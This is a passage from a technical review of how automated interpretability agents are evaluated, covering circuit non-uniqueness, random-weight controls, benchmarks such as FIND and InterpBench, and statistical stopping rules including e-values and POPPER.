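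In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average, but circuits from two searches within the same band overlapped by only 38%, so almost all of the difference came from the search itself rather than from specialisation. The connections that appeared for only one band were not specialised either. Adding them to the connections common to all conditions improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism.

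Mahale argues that this isn't true of the circuits in that study. If it were, the conflicting statements would be conflicting descriptions of one mechanism. The circuits agreed, right or wrong, on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% for all but the smallest model, but they did not correct for chance. Two circuits that are each right on 92% of examples will agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, even if their errors are unrelated. The average accuracies of the four larger models imply chance agreement of 79% to 92%, almost the same as the range they observed. The two studies are therefore compatible on this measure, and neither shows that different circuits fail on the same examples.

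Bayat Makou and colleagues do disagree with Mahale about what a difference in structure means, partly because they used different circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on about half of the examples. Circuits that can barely do the task reveal little about whether good explanations are unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose settings that kept most of the model's accuracy, and the core their circuits share is direct evidence of common machinery. Mahale has no equivalent test. But Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words and kept the search method mostly fixed, so they did not test how most of Mahale's seven choices would affect their circuits.

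Their transfer test also can't show that a circuit uses the same method as the one it replaces, because two different methods of copying would both work on rare and common words. To check that their procedure can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, as they should. But the two rules require different answers, so the check doesn't cover two mechanisms that give the same answer, as in the spam filter.

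An agent should search at least three times and keep the connections that appear in most of the resulting circuits. If the circuits are versions of one mechanism, this should recover the part they share. If they have little in common, the agent should not present any of them as the mechanism.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases where interpretability methods produce plausible findings on neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For instance, sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number.

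The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers. Using any layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than by guessing. But they did about as well on copies of BERT with random weights, and the difference wasn't statistically significant at any layer. Random layers preserve information about the input words, so a probe can still learn which words go with good reviews. The probes' success therefore didn't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. For parts of speech, probes did do better on the trained model's middle layers than on the random copies, though this gap was much smaller than the gap between the trained model and guessing.

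The same control would work for an interpretability agent. A researcher makes copies of the subject model with random weights and gives each to the agent with the same instructions, tools and budget. The test that scored the original explanation then scores the new ones. If B is the number of random copies and b is the number whose explanation scores at least as well as the original, the p-value is

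p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 20 copies, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the original score and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent, 20 extra runs would cost $8 to $34 per feature. The transcripts would also be informative, because an agent that describes a clear mechanism in every random network would probably have described one in the real model whatever that model contained.

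The agent must not be able to tell which network is which. A language model with entirely random weights writes gibberish, so an agent that sees its output will easily identify it. Randomising only the layer under study is less conspicuous, and it tests more specifically whether training that layer made a difference. Other versions shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the model.

This control catches explanations the method would have produced even for a random network, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained model. Random copies of the spam filter would seldom contain a neuron that separates spam from ordinary email, so "this neuron flags links" and "this neuron flags prizes" would both pass.

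### Whether uniqueness matters

Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. On the pragmatic view of understanding, researchers could treat explanations of networks the same way, and Méloux and colleagues accept this as a reasonable position. Researchers have already used this view to defend a patching method. Makelov and others argued that the method could produce its effect through a normally dormant pathway, and its defenders replied that its explanations still predicted and controlled the model.

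The XOR network partly supports the reply. All 85 circuits give the right answer on every combination of inputs, so anyone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them. But an engineer who wants to disable the behaviour can't choose so freely, because removing one circuit may leave another that still works.

In the spam filter, the reply fails for prediction as well, because each explanation passed all its tests and can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the company starts to receive newsletters, which contain links but no prizes, and wants the filter to let them through. Someone who believes "it flags prizes" will expect no problem, but the filter will flag every newsletter. Someone who believes "it flags links" will expect the filter to stop catching spam if an engineer removes the link neuron. They may therefore reject that repair, although the filter would then let the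 newsletters through and still catch every email that mentions a prize.

The agent had no newsletters in its test set and no sign that it needed any, although a pragmatist could fairly answer that the tests were too narrow and neither explanation should have passed. The agent doesn't need a unique explanation if every explanation that passes supports the same predictions and interventions, but it can't know whether they do if it has found only one. It can look for a second explanation that passes, work out where the two would disagree, and run those experiments. If they don't disagree anywhere that matters for the intended use, either will do. If the agent can't run the deciding experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that it report every explanation that still passes. For the spam filter, the agent would report that the filter may flag emails for links, for prizes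 or for either one, and that the emails tested so far don't show which.

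## Testing agents against known answers

A researcher who built a mechanism knows which explanation of it is right, even when several fit the evidence. Researchers can therefore calibrate an agent by running it on networks whose workings they know, counting how often it explains them correctly, and using that success rate to judge its reports on networks that nobody understands. If an agent correctly explains 80 of 100 planted mechanisms, a reader might give its next report an 80% chance of being right.

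Testing an agent against known answers assumes that the known cases are similar in difficulty to the unknown ones. Suppose an agent correctly explains 90% of components that do one simple thing and 40% of components that do several. If 80 of 100 planted mechanisms are simple, it will score 80%. In a real model where only one component in five is simple, the same agent would be right 50% of the time. We could correct for this if we knew the real mix, but finding the mix would require understanding the components. Enlarging the test to 10,000 planted mechanisms in the same proportions would reduce the margin of error, but the agent would still score 80%.

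### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and some imitate a neuron that responds to a concept such as road transport. Others look up facts but have a flaw. For example, one gives the capital of any country except those in South America. The agent can't see the code. It chooses inputs, reads the outputs, and decides when it has enough data to write a description.

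In one run, an agent built on GPT-4 tested a function on "car" and five unrelated words. "Car" scored 0.98 and the rest scored almost nothing, so the agent tried other vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" scored above 0.95, while "airplane", "boat" and "submarine" scored close to zero. The agent correctly concluded that the function responds to ground transport.

The agent did worse on a function that drops steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. These results were enough to locate the drop, but the agent misread them and reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0.

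The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success rate depended heavily on the test. For functions on strings of letters, the agent had to write code as well as a description, and only 23% of its programs passed a test that required exact matches with the function's outputs. The test for descriptions was easier. A judge read each description and picked which of three input-output pairs came from the function. The descriptions scored 82%, compared with 33% for guessing. The two wrong pairs came from other functions chosen at random, so a vague description could easily pass.

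The agent also searched too narrowly. It tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", from which it could learn nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to the *New York Times*. It scored 56% on functions that respond to concepts. When GPT-4 received ten example inputs, two of them related to the concept, it scored 89% without running any experiments. An agent that started from the same examples and then experimented also scored 89%. On functions that look up facts, though, experimenting raised the score from 74% to 92%.

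Agents often missed small regions where a function behaved differently. For example, if a function treats South American countries differently, an agent that tests ten countries chosen at random will miss the exception about half the time because its sample includes none from that continent.

These success rates are out of date because the agents ran on models from 2023. A more lasting limitation is that the agent only sees inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that explanations based only on behaviour can be valuable if they extend to new inputs, but they don't describe a mechanism. Schwettmann and colleagues regard the skills that FIND tests as "necessary, but not sufficient".

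### Networks built from programs

To test explanations of mechanisms, researchers need networks whose inner workings they know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers from a collection called InterpBench. Each began as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler turned the program into network weights, so researchers know which component carries out which step.

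Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. InterpBench therefore trains a second network to match the compiled one component by component, and penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit. The penalty matters because a small network with spare capacity can support many explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

Like the compiled network that Miller and colleagues used, one of the programs outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The network does this with two components. An MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, marks whether each token is an "x". An attention head in the next layer averages these marks over the tokens so far.

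Khan and colleagues described each of the 163 components in the 84 circuits and gave it one of five role labels. For example, the MLP that detects "x" is an "indicator", and the head that averages is an "aggregator". They left out InterpBench's two versions of the Mary-and-John task because a language model might have memorized the published answer.

### How HyVE tests a hypothesis

Their agent, HyVE (short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives the circuit and explains one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it investigated the MLP that detects "x" as follows:

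1. It compared the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of each other.
2. It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".
3. It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", then did the reverse. The model's answer changed by 97% and 99% of the amount expected if the token itself had changed.
4. It accepted the hypothesis and, after examining the other component, chose the label "indicator".

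HyVE moves on when an experiment supports its hypothesis. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, HyVE proposes another, up to three. At each stage it has five attempts to get its code to run. If it runs out of hypotheses, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two AI judges scored the quality of each description as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the lower score counted. People rated the test plans for 17 of the components.

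| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The five role labels are easier to guess than they look. Every attention head has one of two labels, and 32 of the 43 are aggregators. Every MLP has one of the other three, and 72 of the 120 are "mappers", which transform each token's value separately. A rule that gave every component the most common label for its type would get 104 of 163 (64%) right without running an experiment, only slightly below Qwen's 67%. HyVE had no access to these frequencies, but 64% is a more useful baseline than the 20% expected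 from guessing evenly among five labels.

An agent can also describe the whole task correctly without understanding the circuit. It sees five input-output examples, and HyVE is instructed to trust them over the mechanisms it has found if they conflict. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model, matched HyVE's 77% accuracy on a subset of 31 tasks. In 12 of them it made observations but no interventions, and in 4 it never loaded the network. It did worse than HyVE on the labels and descriptions of individual components, so these are the better measure of whether an agent has understood a mechanism.

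### Where the agents failed

HyVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations. One of the researchers checked 17 components, and the hypotheses fully followed for 16 of them with each of the three larger models and for 7 with Qwen. The larger models had more trouble testing their hypotheses.

Some plans tested only part of a hypothesis. In a network that detects spam keywords, an agent proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to patch the MLP, ablate one of its neurons and see whether performance dropped. These tests could show that the MLP matters, but not that it uses earlier tokens, which an MLP can't do by itself.

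A similar problem arose with the attention head that averages the "x" marks. According to one description, the head attends mainly to "x" tokens, but it actually attends equally to all the tokens so far. One proposed test was to ablate the head and measure the effect on the output. Ablation would have damaged the output whether or not the description was correct, so it couldn't have revealed the mistake, but looking at the head's attention weights would have.

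GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code failed. Agents often gave arrays the wrong shape, misused the software library, or miscounted positions because of the extra token that marks the start of a text. After five failed attempts, an agent must decide with the evidence it has. Since its instructions favour rejecting a hypothesis when the results are ambiguous, a bug can lead it to reject a correct one. GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than either of the other two large models.

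Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its validation stage, so that the first hypothesis became the final explanation. The share of whole tasks it described correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. Validation therefore improved the explanations, but most of the correct answers didn't depend on it.

To decide whether to trust a report, a reader would want to know how often HyVE is right when it marks a hypothesis "supported", compared with when it runs out of attempts. Khan and colleagues found that models with fewer unresolved components tended to produce better explanations. But the comparison covered four models and doesn't show how much more reliable a supported explanation is than an unresolved one from the same model.

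### From small networks to Llama

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to complete sums of the form "A+B+C=". Other researchers had found the circuit, but Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components themselves. Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the end of the sum. Setting the output of the main head for A to zero reduced the model's accuracy on 99 sums from 100% to 19%. Doing the same to the main head for C reduced it only to 75%, because two backup heads also carry C.

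They deliberately kept four components that hardly affect the model's answer but seem to contain it under the logit lens, a tool that reads a component's output as though it were the model's final prediction. For the last layer's MLP, the correct answer was among the top five predictions on 57% of the sums, but removing that MLP lowered accuracy by just one percentage point.

Using Claude, HyVE did well on one of the backup heads. It first proposed that the head was a main carrier of C, but rejected this when ablating the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with the other two heads that carry C. Accuracy fell further than when only those two were ablated. The completeness test in Wang and colleagues' study relies on the same kind of joint ablation.

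Three people rated the descriptions of all ten components. If a partly correct description counts as half, the averages can be set beside those for the small networks:

| Language model | Description quality, small networks | Correct / partly correct / wrong, Llama | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 / 3 / 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.20 |

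The two sets of averages come from different kinds of judges, so the rise for Claude and GPT-5.4 may mean little, but the difference in judges is less likely to explain the change in ranking. Gemini had the best descriptions on the small networks and by far the worst on Llama, where it often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component caused the answer. The small networks probably contained few misleading signals of this kind, since their training penalised activity outside the circuit. Anyone who had used the small-network description scores to choose an agent for Llama would have chosen Gemini. Ten components in one circuit can't show how often calibration fails in this way.

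### Circuits that people have already explained

Researchers can test an agent on circuits that human experts have already explained, instead of on artificial networks. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses of ordinary language models. The circuits range from eight attention heads, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete acronyms, to 64, which LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit.

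For comparison, the same Claude model explained each component in one pass, using the results of a fixed set of experiments. Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the experts. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage, much as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison with Delphi.

The scoring was lenient because the judge always had to pick one description from a list of two to seven. For example, the circuit for choosing a later year has two descriptions, one covering only MLPs and the other only attention heads, so an explanation could match the right one without being very accurate.

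The published answers may also be wrong. The agent's disagreement with a published label prompted the check on the "previous-token head", which did not match its name on most of the texts. This may be because the check used ordinary texts, whereas the original researchers had used the label for Mary-and-John sentences. But the agent's own experiments didn't consistently show the pattern either.

The box-tracking circuit provides stronger evidence. Its discoverers described 40 of its heads as fetching the object from the box in question. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. For 28 of the heads, the correct object received the most attention in less than half of the examples, and for one head it did so in only 2%. An agent graded against the original description could therefore lose marks for describing such a head accurately.

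Comparing final answers also doesn't measure how the agent reached them. In one experiment, the agent replaced Mary and John with a company and its client to check whether a head responds only to people. The one-pass system can't follow up an idea like this, but it gets the same score if its description is equally close to the published one.

The score doesn't penalise unsupported additions, either. The agent correctly reported that a head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence promotes the person who isn't acting. But it also claimed that the head follows a rule about turn-taking in social interactions, and that this "makes evolutionary sense". A judge who only has to pick the closest of six descriptions can ignore such claims, though a reviewer who read the agent's record might question them.

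### Remembering the answer

The agent may also have seen the answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any tools, it gave the correct roles of at least 16 of the 18 heads in their version. It also put two heads in a group where they don't belong. GPT-5, the judge, had memorized parts of the circuit too.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while working on it and mostly used its own wording. It also made mistakes, even though it could list the right answers when asked directly.

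Informed guessing is harder to rule out than memory. Claude repeatedly said that it didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, yet it often produced an outline close to the published one. An agent that knows what heads do in other circuits can guess plausible roles for the heads in a new circuit. If memory and guessing account for some of an agent's successes, its success rate will overestimate how often it would succeed on a mechanism unlike any that researchers have published.

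To find out whether Claude was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real result when α is 0 and only noise when α is 1. On the Mary-and-John task, accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially for both the agent and the one-pass system. The fall is good evidence that the experiments affected Claude's answers, because noise would have made little difference if Claude had recalled each head's number from memory.

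It's less clear why moderate noise did so little damage. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have found the real pattern through the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and α is 0.6. "Mary" keeps at least 32% in the corrupted result, and shuffling moves the other 48% to a random word. That word will usually get more attention than "Mary" in a single sentence, but it changes between sentences, so the right name would still stand out over ten.

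Even the fall at high noise has another possible explanation. Claude might remember the list of roles in the circuit and use the experiments only to decide which role fits each head. Noise would make that harder too, but an agent that worked this way would fail if a head did something that wasn't on the list. Planted mechanisms that nobody has published would be a better test. InterpBench reduces the risk of recall by using 84 obscure programs instead of a few famous circuits, but it is also public.

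### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap two sets of weights separately: the KQ weights, which determine where a head attends, and the OV weights, which determine what it passes on. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

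Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a swap. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the two square roots are 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.15.

The silhouette score measures how well a set of groups fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. The table gives the average score over all heads for groupings by experts, the agent and the one-pass system, and for random groupings.

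| Circuit | Experts | Agent, average (best run) | One pass, average (best run) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | −0.28 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | −0.24 |

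Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, so they found some real structure, but on average their groups were barely coherent. The experts' groups weren't much better in absolute terms, and for the colours task their score was close to zero. Either those heads don't fall into neat groups, or the distance doesn't capture part of what they have in common. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but need their input in different forms, so swapping their weights would break both. The opposite error is also possible, because two heads that barely affect the output will look similar whatever they do.

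The main evidence that the score is meaningful is that it tends to agree with expert answers. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores were also closer to the published ones, but in Pythia there was almost no relationship. Agreement with experts is an awkward way to validate a measure meant to replace expert answers, especially when some of those answers may be wrong.

Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to choose the most coherent of several runs, since results vary a lot from run to run. They call it a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it evaluates the groups but not their descriptions. If an agent sorted every head into the right group but mixed up all the descriptions, its score would stay the same.

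## Rules for when to stop experimenting

An agent studying an unfamiliar network has no known correct explanation to check its own against, so its designers have to give it a rule for when to stop. Researchers use or propose five such rules.

| Rule | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declares itself finished | MAIA; the circuit agent of Haklay and colleagues | The evidence convinced the agent | Whether it should convince anyone else |
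| The budget runs out | HyVE, after three hypotheses | Nothing about the explanation | Whether one more experiment would have changed the answer |
| The scores pass a set mark | The Claude Code baseline of Liu and colleagues | The explanation passed those tests once | Whether it would pass on new texts |
| The leading hypothesis stops changing and no new counterexample appears | InterpAgent | The agent has run out of better ideas and of tests that break its best one | Whether better ideas or harder tests exist |
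| Predictions hold across diverse inputs | Barez's proposal | The explanation works on the inputs tried | Whether they differed in the way that matters |

Many agents combine these rules. Liu and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, which they told to repeat a nine-step analysis of a feature until its explanation passed every test or it had completed ten rounds. Readers need to know which condition ended the run. A pass in the tenth round is weaker evidence than a pass in the first, because the agent has had ten chances to pass by luck.

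*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) lets the agent decide when to stop experimenting. The agent receives a description of a concept and has to find the matching sparse autoencoder feature. It writes texts, up to 64 per request, sees which features they activate, and revises its candidates until it submits one. The benchmark then tests that feature by steering and on texts the agent never saw. An agent that stops too early will probably score badly, even if it is confident in its answer.

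### InterpAgent's loop

InterpAgent, the multi-agent system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, has an unusually explicit stopping rule. It starts with one or more descriptions of a feature and repeats four steps:

1. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model.
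2. It scores the description on seven metrics.
3. It ranks the descriptions on each metric and averages the ranks.
4. It looks at the weakest metrics and writes new descriptions that differ from the earlier ones.

Three of the metrics are detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity. For two more, a language model rates how well the description fits individual texts and how well it captures the strongest examples. The last two compare the feature's activations on the two sets of texts, using the p-value of a t-test and Cohen's d, which is the gap between the averages measured in standard deviations.

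The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, typically five. It ends early if the same description stays on top, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new control texts reveal no new false positives. The rank condition adds little, because a description's rank can't improve when rivals join the list, so a leader that stays on top with the same scores meets it automatically. The false-positive condition is more useful, but the agent writes the control texts itself and may not think of the ones that would disprove its description.

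One feature shows both that the loop can work well and that its scores are noisy. The original label described knowledge and understanding of technology but missed that the texts were in informal French. All four refinements mentioned French. But two of them, which both described informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, had Cohen's d values of 2.24 and −0.72. The negative value means that the texts that should have activated the feature did so less than the controls. Two sets of 12 texts evidently can't rank such similar descriptions.

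The winning description ranked first because of its score on an unusual version of fuzzing. InterpAgent marks one or two random words in each activating text and scores a description higher when the judge accepts those words as the cause of the activation. Random words usually aren't the cause, so a judge that applied a good description correctly would often reject them. The winner scored 0.75 on this metric, and every other description scored 0. Based on the published scores, the top two would tie without this metric.

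If two or more descriptions with different meanings score well and none beats the others across the metrics, InterpAgent flags the feature as having several meanings and reports them all. It did this for a feature that seemed to respond to scientific terms as well as to code and equations. Reporting both is better than forcing a choice. However, two descriptions can also both score well because they are rival accounts of a single meaning that the tests haven't separated, as with the two accounts of the spam filter.

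### What refinement gained

To measure the benefit of refinement, the team compared each feature's original label with the descriptions from four rounds, all written by the same language model. A refined description ranked first for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper concludes that refined descriptions are consistently better than the original labels.

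But four of the five candidates were refinements, so if all five were equally good, a refinement would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's refinements won almost exactly that often, and Claude's won for 50 features, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won almost twice as often as chance would predict. The 80% baseline may be a little too high, because four paraphrases tend to get similar scores. If they were identical, they would win only 50% of the time by chance. Comparing only the original and final descriptions would avoid this problem.

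The paper also reports that the improvement tends to come in the first one or two rounds. These are the shares of features for which each candidate ranked first in layer 17 of the subject model:

| Language model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
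| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

Gemini was the only model that did best in its first round, and no single round is clearly the best one to stop after. Cost doesn't determine when to stop either, since the whole loop costs about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini and an estimated 12 cents with GPT-5.4. But more rounds aren't always better, because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes revised a correct explanation into a worse one.

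### Checking until the result looks good

An agent could replace these scores with a significance test. The experimenter states a null hypothesis, the claim to rule out, such as "this description predicts no better than a coin flip". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An experimenter who rejects it whenever p is below 0.05 will make a false discovery at most 5% of the time.

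That holds for one test at a sample size chosen in advance. An agent that tests after every new text and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 gets many chances at a false discovery, because it stops when luck favours the description and continues when it doesn't. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the effect in 1969. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for the chance of at least one false discovery:

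| Number of checks | Hit-or-miss results | Normally distributed measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Hit-or-miss results start lower because the first five checks can't produce a false discovery. Five identical results in a row have a probability of 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold, so a two-sided test needs at least six. An agent that compares activation strengths can make a false discovery within those first few checks, so the right-hand column applies to it.

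An agent that keeps collecting data and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will eventually confirm a hypothesis even if it is false. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a false positive rate of 53% after 1,000 checks of normally distributed data, and 100% if the checks continue without limit. Pocock's remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. An experimenter who plans ten checks should stop early only if p is below about 0.01, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. In a lymphoma trial with five checks, the last one gave p below 0.05 but not below the required 0.0158, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

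This remedy requires a fixed number of checks, but an interpretability agent usually decides what to do next as it goes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that even if the agent reports every test, the guarantee behind a p-value may no longer hold once earlier results have influenced which test comes next or when testing ends.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

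E-values are designed for experiments of this kind. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, defines an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares an e-value to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

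Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that a description will beat a coin at predicting whether a feature activates. Before each test, the gambler stakes 60% of the current total on a correct prediction. A hit multiplies the total by 1.6 and a miss multiplies it by 0.4. If the description is no better than a coin, the expected multiplier is at most

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1

so the gambler can't expect a profit. The agent stops and rejects the null hypothesis when the total reaches £20. Seven straight hits are enough, since 1.6⁷ is about 26.8, and so are nine hits and one miss, which give 1.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 27.5. Each further miss takes about two more hits to make up.

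The threshold is 1/α times the starting £1, where α is the acceptable rate of false discoveries. Here α is 0.05, so the threshold is £20. If bets on more than 5% of useless descriptions ever reached £20, a gambler who always quit at that point would end with more than £1 on average, which fair bets don't allow. The rate therefore stays at or below 5% whether the agent checks ten times or ten thousand. The agent can change its stake or choose a different kind of text after each result, provided it does so before it sees the next activation.

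This freedom can require more texts. After 15 hits and 5 misses, an ordinary test planned for 20 texts would reject the hypothesis that the description does no better than a coin, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The gambler would have only £11.81, and would have stopped only if the total had reached £20 along the way. InterpAgent's descriptions of 14 neurons were right 75% of the time on average. At that rate, the gambler would have £7.21 after 16 texts, with 12 hits and 4 misses, so the agent would need more texts. With these stakes, a description that is right between 50% and about 66% of the time tends to lose money, even though it beats a coin. Smaller stakes would let the gambler detect such a description, but more slowly.

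Multiplication is valid here because each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. Two agents that tested a description on the same texts couldn't multiply their totals, because a lucky result on those texts would count twice. They could average their totals instead, since *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) points out that the average of two e-values is always an e-value.

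### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, an agent system built around e-values. POPPER tests hypotheses in fields such as biology and economics, but like interpretability agents, its agents choose their own experiments and decide as they go when to stop.

In POPPER, one agent proposes an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis. A language model checks that the experiment is relevant, and another agent runs it and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this to an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, as in the published example, e = 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.24, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces the combined e-value.

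The example concerns whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. The first test gave p = 1, for a total of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which multiplied the total by 5.33 to make 2.67. The third failed to produce a result, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047, worth 23.1. The final total was 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. (This total fits only if the failed test counted as p = 1 and halved the evidence.)

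The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment must be true as well.
- **Sequential information.** Each e-value must be valid given the earlier results. The agent therefore chooses each test from the names and descriptions of the datasets, without seeing the data, and its training must be independent of that data.
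- **Stopping.** The decision to stop can depend only on the data collected so far.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which removed any real relationship. They set α to 10% and tested POPPER on a benchmark covering six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. Power is the share of true hypotheses that POPPER confirmed.

| Measure | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
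|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives with p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER came close to its target false-positive rate on all three datasets while confirming about 60% of the true hypotheses. But the formula did not keep false positives low when the language model broke its assumptions. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 dataset to 78%.

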